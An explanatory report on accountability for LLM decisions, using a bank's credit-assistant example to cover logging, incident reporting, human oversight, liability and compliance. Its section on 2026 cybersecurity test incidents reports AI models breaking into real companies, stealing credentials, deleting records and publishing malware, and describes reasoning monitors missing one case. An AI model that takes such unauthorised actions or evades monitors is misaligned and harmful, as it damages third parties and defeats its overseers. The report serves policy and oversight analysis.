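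The bank could test this by running the same 200 loan files through the old and new versions with everything else unchanged. If the old version gets 2 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, the update has almost certainly made errors more common. The bank still couldn't be sure that the update caused this applicant's error, because the old version also made some. The test is only possible if the provider still offers the old version.

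A log does not establish that an output was correct, because it can accurately record a wrong figure. It might also show that the credit officer had the payslip open for four seconds, but not whether the officer read the income.

A model's own account of what it did also needs checking. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins mainly to the test set-up, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later reran parts of the transcript from one model, Claude Mythos 5, with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model wrote more often that harm was possible, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Similarly, if a credit memo says "income taken from the latest payslip", the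 bank should check that against the retrieval log.

### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough to trace an error in a bank's lending decision also contains the applicant's payslips and a record of how long each loan officer spends on every file. EU data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months. If a bank deletes all its logs at six months, it cannot investigate a complaint that arrives in the eighth. Keeping them all indefinitely would make a data breach worse for its customers.

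Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, preferring metadata (such as times and version numbers) to raw text, and recording who reads the logs. They also warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers. Credit officers face this risk, since a manager could use the log to push them to review memos faster, which would make the reviews worse.

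A trail that nobody can alter also conflicts with a duty to delete. The bank could avoid this conflict by storing documents separately and putting only their hashes in the trail, so that it could delete a payslip without breaking the chain. It should not hash an income figure on its own, because anyone could hash every plausible income until one matched. Combining the figure with a random value before hashing, and deleting that value along with the document, prevents this.

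After the deletion, however, the bank could no longer show what the payslip said. It would be sensible to keep the full content until the applicant's deadline for contesting the decision has passed, and longer if a complaint is open. After that, versions, approvals and hashes are probably enough.

### Serious-incident reporting

An incident-reporting rule must specify what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it and what happens after it is filed. California's SB 53 is a useful example.

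California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, written before the bill became law, gives loss of control over a model and leaks of its weights as examples. Under the final law, however, either of these generally counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

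A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the California Legislature. Large developers must also give the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

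From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Neither regime is designed for one wrong income figure, so the bank needs its own rule. It could require officers to tell the manager responsible for the credit assistant, within one working day, about any error that affected a decision. The manager would then tell the provider and use the logs to find other memos that involved the same model version and type of document. Finding these memos may be the best practical reason to keep good logs, because most people affected by such an error will not know to complain.

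### The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

Anthropic began searching its test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found, and its September assessment adds a fourth.

All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

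| Model | What it did | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code, where 15 systems installed it within about an hour; used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems | 30 July |
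| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task | 9 September |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found the first three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It had reached two of them when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-ins. It also told the team that runs PyPI.

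Discovery was much slower. Anthropic found the earliest of the three incidents, from April, about three months after it occurred, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. A deadline that starts at discovery, such as California's 15 days, does not limit these delays. Anthropic already had the transcripts but had not examined them closely enough. When it later widened its search, an initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total, for Claude to review more closely.

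Anthropic tested whether its newer automated monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The systems that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's July account does not name any regulator among the recipients. The company may have told one confidentially, but California's law, SB 53, probably did not require it to. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in, and Anthropic's incidents caused no known injuries. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this gap a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more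 regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Whether the EU's rules covered the tests depends partly on whether the models were already on sale there.

The public therefore learned of the incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI later released six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). At least one report came from a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

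OpenAI's prompt public disclosure was clearly useful because it led Anthropic to search its records. If OpenAI had reported only to a state office that published an anonymised summary the following January, Anthropic might have kept running the same faulty tests for months.

Early reports can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic reported access to a database with several hundred rows of data, but not that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, whereas the September assessment found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR, which was not involved in either account, agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. A good reporting rule would require a short notice within days and a fuller report later. Companies could then disclose an incident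 before they understood it, but would still have to correct their first explanation.

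## Human oversight of outputs

A bank can use its logs to trace a wrong income figure after it has refused the applicant. Human oversight gives the bank a chance to catch the error earlier, or to stop it from affecting other people. In experiments, however, people have often missed errors in text written by LLMs. Their success seems to depend on how easily they can check the text and how much help they get.

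### Four forms of oversight

Chaturvedi and colleagues found four forms of oversight in the literature. A person can review each output before anyone uses it ("human in the loop") or supervise the system's behaviour across many outputs ("human on the loop"). Staff can also escalate difficult cases to a named person, and someone can have authority to override an output or stop the system. The table applies these forms to the bank.

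| Form | Information the person needs | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of each output | The memo next to the source documents, with the passages the model used | Enough to compare every figure that affects the decision | To correct the memo, or discard it and work from the documents |
| Supervision of overall behaviour | Error rates, corrections and complaints, by model version and group of applicants | Regular hours set aside for it | To order tests, restrict the system's use or pause it |
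| Escalation to a named person | The complete file and the reason for escalating | A deadline for replying, with the loan decision on hold until then | To decide the case and demand help from technical staff |
| Override or stop | What the system is doing now and what stopping it would interrupt | Someone on duty whenever the system runs, and a manual process to fall back on | To act without first asking the manager who promised the savings |

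Individual review and monitoring catch different errors. A bank's credit officer who reviews one memo at a time may not notice that errors have doubled since the model was updated on Monday. A supervisor could see the increase in the weekly figures but would not know which applicants it had affected. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that effective monitoring can protect people better than a perfunctory check of every case. That seems right for future applicants, but monitoring helps those the bank has already refused only if someone reopens their files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the two according to the stakes, with individual review for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

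Effective oversight depends on the person as well as the arrangement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In other words, the officer must be able to change the outcome, understand the case and the system, stay attentive, and want to find errors. A bonus based on the number of memos approved would discourage the officer from staying attentive and looking for errors.

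Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. Both end with an officer's approval, so they can look identical in the file. Counting corrections is one way to tell them apart. If 4 per cent of memos contain serious errors, an officer who has approved 500 memos without changing any has probably missed about 20.

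### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For credit systems, it will apply from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
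- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so having a person present is not enough. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that a person "be able to override".

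Neither article sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of cases per reviewer or an acceptable rate of missed errors. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, with exceptions for policing and border control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into practical questions for a hiring system, including whether more than one person oversees each case, whether the interface offers alternatives to a single prediction, and how the system alerts overseers to problems. A bank would have to answer the same questions itself. A regulator could argue that nobody can interpret a credit memo correctly in two minutes, but the Act contains no figure to support this.

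The duty to address automation bias is particularly hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 places this duty on the provider, although the deployer controls several causes of the bias, such as workload and working conditions. This mismatch matters most when a bank buys a finished product, because a bank that builds its own credit assistant controls both the screen design and the officers' workload.

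Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement. A banner saying "AI can make mistakes" might make officers aware of the bias without changing how they work. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce over-reliance, since Article 14 calls for effective oversight. This reading is sensible, although the article's text mentions only awareness. Enforcement would be difficult either way, because a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that bias caused it. They suggest that experts examine the conditions of review, for instance by checking the time stamps on officers' decisions.

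Automation bias also weakens the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, because a "preparatory" memo largely determines the result if officers routinely accept its income figure.

### Experiments on people checking AI outputs

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two types of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a wrong income figure, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the bias partly to mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own.

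Experience only partly protects people from bias towards an AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and was not an LLM. Fluent text might make the bias worse, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

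In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-generated replies to 18 patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Ninety per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk.

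Training does not seem to prevent doctors from being misled by AI errors. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored an average of 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

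The trial's title attributes this gap to automation bias, but the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that received no advice. Some of the gap may come from correct recommendations helping the group that received them.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating for each case. The rating averaged the judgements of three other LLMs. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the remedy worked, but the result suggests that reviewers do better when something directs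 their attention to doubtful cases.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data from published studies during real work on six medical reviews. Either Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, or people did everything. Across 9,341 items, the checked LLM data were wrong 9.0 per cent of the time and the human-only data 11.0 per cent. Rates of major error were similar, at 2.5 and 2.7 per cent, and using the LLM saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The comparison does not show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught, but it shows that an LLM with human review can match or slightly exceed the accuracy of people working alone.

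This task resembles the bank's more than diagnosis does, because a checker can compare each item with a page. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. The bank could make checking easier by showing the payslip next to the income figure, but missing information would still be a problem. *For the record*, a review of clinical note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, but notes that omissions are harder to spot. If the bank's memo leaves out a second job, for example, the officer has no figure to check.

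### What two-minute and eight-minute reviews cost

The following figures are invented. A bank produces 300 memos a day, 12 of which contain serious errors. Officers who spend eight minutes on each memo catch half the errors, and those who spend two minutes catch a fifth. An hour of an officer's time costs €50.

| | No review | Two minutes each | Eight minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 0 | 10 hours | 40 hours |
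| Staff cost per day | €0 | €500 | €2,000 |
| Errors caught per day | 0 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Errors missed per day | 12 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Errors missed in 250 working days | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,500 |

The longer reviews take 30 more hours a day and catch 3.6 more errors, so each additional error caught takes about 8.3 hours and costs €417. The longer reviews are worth the money if a missed error does more than €417 of damage. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost. A wrongly refused loan could easily cost an applicant more than €417, but the bank pays for the review and the applicant bears much of the loss. A bank that counted only its own costs might therefore choose two-minute reviews when eight-minute reviews would be better overall.

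Longer reviews bring diminishing returns. Lijo uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, where κ is the average time needed to find one. If eight minutes catch half of the errors, κ is about 11.5 minutes. Doubling the reviews to 16 minutes would then raise the number of errors caught from six of the 12 to nine, but it would also raise the daily review time from 40 hours to 80, or more than 13 extra hours for each additional error.

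In Lijo's model, a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against the harm from errors will check less as the LLM improves. The work gets faster, but the same number of errors get through until the LLM is so good that checking is no longer worth the effort. Similarly, the bank's managers might respond to a more accurate model by shortening reviews, and applicants would gain little.

When an LLM does a task, checking its output can take up most of the remaining human work. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the model alone took an average of 4.5 minutes per article, compared with 64.5 minutes when a person verified the result and about 240 minutes for extraction by hand. A bank that plans its staffing around the 4.5-minute figure will not have enough staff to do the checking.

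### Do oversight rules just shift the blame?

Critics argue that oversight rules protect organisations more than the people affected. *Humanwashing* (2026) draws on two earlier versions of this argument. Ben Green argues that people generally cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, so the policies give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it.

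A credit officer with a two-minute target is in this position. The officer signed the memo, but managers set the target, technical staff built the retrieval system and the provider changed the model. In the invented example, an officer who meets the target misses four out of five errors. Whatever the officer's legal exposure, disciplining them would not make the next officer better at finding errors.

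This is a strong argument against nominal review, but the bank could improve its review in several ways. One is to spend more time on the memos most likely to contain errors. Suppose software compares each memo with the payslip and flags 60 memos, which contain nine of the 12 errors. Officers spend eight minutes on each flagged memo and two on each of the other 240. They would catch about 5.1 errors in 16 hours, compared with six errors in 40 hours if every memo got eight minutes. If the flags were no better than chance, officers would catch only about 3.1 errors in the same 16 hours, so the bank would need to check a random sample of unflagged memos thoroughly to find out what the software misses.

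Reviewers also need accurate evidence about the system. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo told one that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may respond differently, but a bank that describes its assistant as "99 per cent accurate" when the true rate is 96 per cent gives its officers a reason to check less.

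Authority to override an output has little practical value if using it damages an officer's career. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that oversight depends on an institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. The bank could exclude time spent on corrections from productivity targets and let officers escalate a case without their line manager's approval.

The bank should also measure how well its reviewers do, for example by planting known errors in practice memos. An officer who catches half of all errors on average would usually find between 6 and 14 out of 20, so a single test is a poor measure of one officer's ability. Pooling the results from all officers would give a much better estimate of how well review works. The bank should also count the correct figures that officers wrongly change, because Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to reduce automation bias can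 make people reject good outputs.

These measures address the critics' objections only if the bank acts on the results. If officers still catch just a fifth of the planted errors after the bank has given them better evidence and more time, the bank should stop counting their review as a safeguard and restrict what the assistant does.

### When the system acts faster than people can follow

A person can review each output only if the system waits for them, and an agent may not wait. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent takes 50 steps for each of the bank's 300 daily applications. Checking each of the 15,000 steps for 30 seconds would take 125 hours a day. If each step independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error, about 5 per cent of applications would contain at least one.

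Errors in an agent's work can also be harder to see. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that a wrong judgement may become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. For example, an agent that misreads a loan applicant's income may use the wrong figure to calculate the affordable repayment, choose a loan category and draft a refusal. A reviewer who sees only the last step will find a consistent file and may miss the error.

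Singapore's framework for agents calls for human approval at set points, which the bank would have to choose. The best candidates are actions that are hard to reverse, such as recording a refusal or sending a letter. The officer should see the original payslip as well as the agent's summary at each of these points. Supervisors could also examine a sample of complete runs.

A stop button is of limited use if the person is slower than the system. If a loan agent wrongly recorded a refusal every ten seconds, it would record 30 in the five minutes a supervisor took to respond to an alert. It would be safer if monitoring software paused the agent automatically and a person decided whether it could resume. False alarms would delay some loans, but a delay is usually easier to correct than 30 wrong refusals.

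Stopping the agent can also cause problems. If it has recorded a refusal but not yet sent the letter, the applicant may wait for a decision that the bank has already recorded. This is why Article 14 refers to a halt "in a safe state", though it does not specify how fast the halt must be. The bank should rehearse the procedure before the agent handles real applications, including how staff will find and finish incomplete cases.

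## Complaints, liability and compensation

Human reviewers will miss some errors, and the people affected then need a way to put things right. Chaturvedi and colleagues sorted the studies in their review by five dimensions of accountability and found that enforcement and redress received the least attention. They give no counts, and their search terms did not include "liability" or "redress", so legal scholarship may have given these topics more attention than the review suggests.

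### From the refusal letter to an appeal

In the bank case, the memo listed the applicant's monthly income as €2,300 instead of €3,200. Suppose the refused loan was for €10,000. The applicant's rights depend heavily on where the bank is.

| Step | European Union | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | Consumer Credit Directive, after a refusal; GDPR, for fully automated decisions; AI Act, from December 2027 | No general duty |
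| Reasons | Consumer Credit Directive; GDPR, for fully automated decisions | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B |
| Correction of the income | GDPR | Fair Credit Reporting Act, for errors in a credit agency's file but not generally in the bank's own memo |
| Human reconsideration | Consumer Credit Directive; GDPR, for fully automated decisions | No general right |
| Appeal | Out-of-court dispute body, data protection authority or court | Complaint to a regulator, or court |

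The rules on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply when a computer decides alone, so the bank would argue that its credit officer made the decision. That defence has been weaker since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant could argue the same about a memo that officers approve in two minutes, but the outcome is uncertain because the memo reports an income rather than predicting repayment as a score does.

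The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive largely avoids this dispute. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, put their own case and request a review, even if a person made the final decision.

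In the United States, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. But a truthful reason can still leave the error undetected. "Insufficient income" correctly describes why the bank refused, and an applicant who earns €3,200 may conclude that the bank wanted more. The bank could easily prevent this by stating the income figure it used. In the EU, the applicant can also request a copy of their personal data, which would include the €2,300 figure.

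Under the GDPR, the bank must correct an inaccurate income figure without undue delay, and normally has a month to respond to the request. Correcting the record does not reverse the refusal, so the applicant also needs a new decision. A different officer should make that decision from the payslip, because someone who starts from the old memo may repeat the mistake. The bank may still refuse the loan for another reason.

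### US guidance that older papers cite

Chaturvedi and colleagues rely on a circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), as the bank customer's route to contest a decision. In it, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on its checklist of sample reasons when those reasons did not accurately explain a refusal. For example, a lender whose system had rejected someone because of their profession should not just cite insufficient income. The circular was about the reasons lenders give for refusals and did not create a right of appeal.

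In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB withdrew the circular, along with a 2022 one on complex algorithms, effective 12 May 2025. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it would not prioritise enforcing the guidance during its review and was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require.

Lenders still have to give specific reasons. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law centre, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, Regulation B or its official interpretations. Courts can still adopt a withdrawn circular's reasoning if they find it persuasive. In practice, applicants may depend more on private lawsuits and state authorities.

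A later change went further by amending Regulation B itself. From 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer refers to disparate impact, which is discrimination through a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. If the payslips the bank's model misreads come mainly from employers whose staff are recent immigrants, an applicant could no longer rely on the regulation's wording to challenge that pattern. However, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

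### What a claimant has to prove

An applicant who wants compensation as well as a new decision generally has to establish four things:

- **Responsible party:** someone the law holds answerable for the error
- **Fault or defect:** careless conduct in a negligence claim, or an unsafe product in a product liability claim
- **Harm:** a loss of a kind that the law compensates
- **Causation:** a link between the fault or defect and that loss

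The harm may be real but small. If the applicant borrows the €10,000 elsewhere for three years at 9 per cent instead of 6, the extra interest comes to about €496. A lawyer could easily cost more. Many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the applicant would have to show that the bank would have approved the loan at the correct income.

Shared responsibility makes it harder to prove who caused the error. Suppose the surviving records suggest a 40 per cent chance that the retrieval system caused it, 35 per cent for the model, and 25 per cent for separate scanning software, each supplied by a different company. A court that requires a probability above 50 per cent could reject the claim against each company, even though one of their products must have caused the error. A log of the model's input and output might show which one did, but the applicant doesn't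 have it.

The applicant would do better to sue the bank, which chose the system and made the decision. The bank could then try to recover the money from its supplier, although their contract may cap the supplier's liability. In the EU, the GDPR offers a more promising claim than negligence because it covers both financial loss and distress. The applicant must show a breach, such as a failure to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, and resulting damage. The Court of Justice has held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the organisation is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise.

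### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, and its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The original text applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out products launched that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

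The refused applicant probably cannot use the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

A patient has a much better claim. Suppose a hospital's note-writing assistant omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The claim could proceed as follows:

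1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
2. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks legally required logging.
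3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.
4. If both the assistant's manufacturer and the supplier of a defective model inside it are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either.

The doctor's failure to check the note does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, because the directive does not allow reductions for a third party's mistake. The manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability by contract. It can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

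These rules deal well with missing evidence, but two questions remain for LLMs, one of which concerns updates. The old directive still governs a model launched before 9 December 2026, unless a later update substantially modifies the model. Where product safety rules set no other test, an update counts as substantial only if it both changes the product in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and affects the hazard. A manufacturer that predicted frequent updates could argue that most of them are not substantial.

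The other question is whether a harmful answer is a defect in software or information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company might rely on that ruling, but the comparison is weak because the company's software generates the advice rather than only printing it as a newspaper does.

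### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and made claims easier to prove, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) notes that it would also have made it easier to sue over discrimination by AI in recruitment.

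In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, confirms the withdrawal, which the Commission approved on 16 July.

The withdrawal leaves an applicant refused credit because of discrimination worse off than the injured patient, because the applicant has no equivalent EU-wide help with proving an AI provider's fault. Even under the proposal, national law would still have decided whether the applicant's financial loss was recoverable.

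### Court cases over chatbot outputs

The clearest ruling against a deployer came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot dated from 2022 and may not have used an LLM, but the reasoning would apply equally to one that did. The ruling helps the loan applicant less, because Moffatt himself relied on the chatbot, whereas the bank, not the applicant, relied on the memo.

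In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the service was defective and had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including product liability, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death.

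In another Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Causation will be difficult to prove because the gunman himself decided to carry out the attack.

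More such claims are arriving. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. If companies settle most of these cases, families may receive money sooner, but courts will have fewer chances to decide what care a chatbot company owes its users.

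### Liability, insurance and regulation

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows more about its system than a regulator does. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that a company has less reason to take precautions when victims are unlikely to sue or when the harm exceeds what it can pay. Both situations can arise with LLMs.

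Liability may give an organisation little financial reason to prevent harm spread across many people if few of them claim compensation successfully. In the earlier invented example, officers who spent two minutes on each memo missed 2,400 serious errors a year. If a fifth of those errors led to wrongful refusals costing applicants €496 each, 480 applicants would lose about €238,000 between them. If only one in 50 claimed successfully, the bank would pay about €4,800 in compensation and have little financial reason to improve. Collective lawsuits can bring compensation closer to applicants' losses, but only if someone discovers that the refusals have a common cause.

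The second problem is that a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth €10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €10 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most €100 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases where a company's conduct also risked a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk while it still could, but courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened.

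Insurance spreads losses and makes victims more likely to be paid. An insurer can also reward precautions, for example by charging a bank less if it keeps good logs and tests updates. But insurers depend on losses not all happening at once. If 1,000 banks each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a major failure in a year, their insurer would expect about 10 claims and rarely see more than 20. If the banks all used one model and failed together, the insurer would see no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. Insurers may respond by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

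Regulation is therefore the better main tool for catastrophic risks, because a regulator can demand precautions before anyone is hurt, whether or not the company could pay for the harm afterwards. It also suits small, widespread harms if the regulator can order compensation, since a fine alone does not compensate the people harmed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, can require firms to set up redress schemes for groups of customers. A similar order could require the bank to search its files for misread payslips, reconsider the refusals and compensate applicants who never knew that a model had got their income wrong.

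## Why test results do not settle compliance

A regulator who wants to order a bank to pay compensation for misread payslips has to show that the bank broke a rule, and cannot do that with a test score alone. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Someone has to translate that requirement into a test staff can run, and then decide what the result means.

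### From a legal duty to a verdict

| Step | In the bank case | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | An appropriate level of accuracy | What is appropriate for a loan decision |
| Technical requirement | Memos state the applicant's income correctly | Whether income is the detail that matters most |
| Metric | Share of memos with a wrong income figure | Whether leaving out a second job counts as an error |
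| Threshold | At most 1 per cent | How many wrong memos are tolerable |
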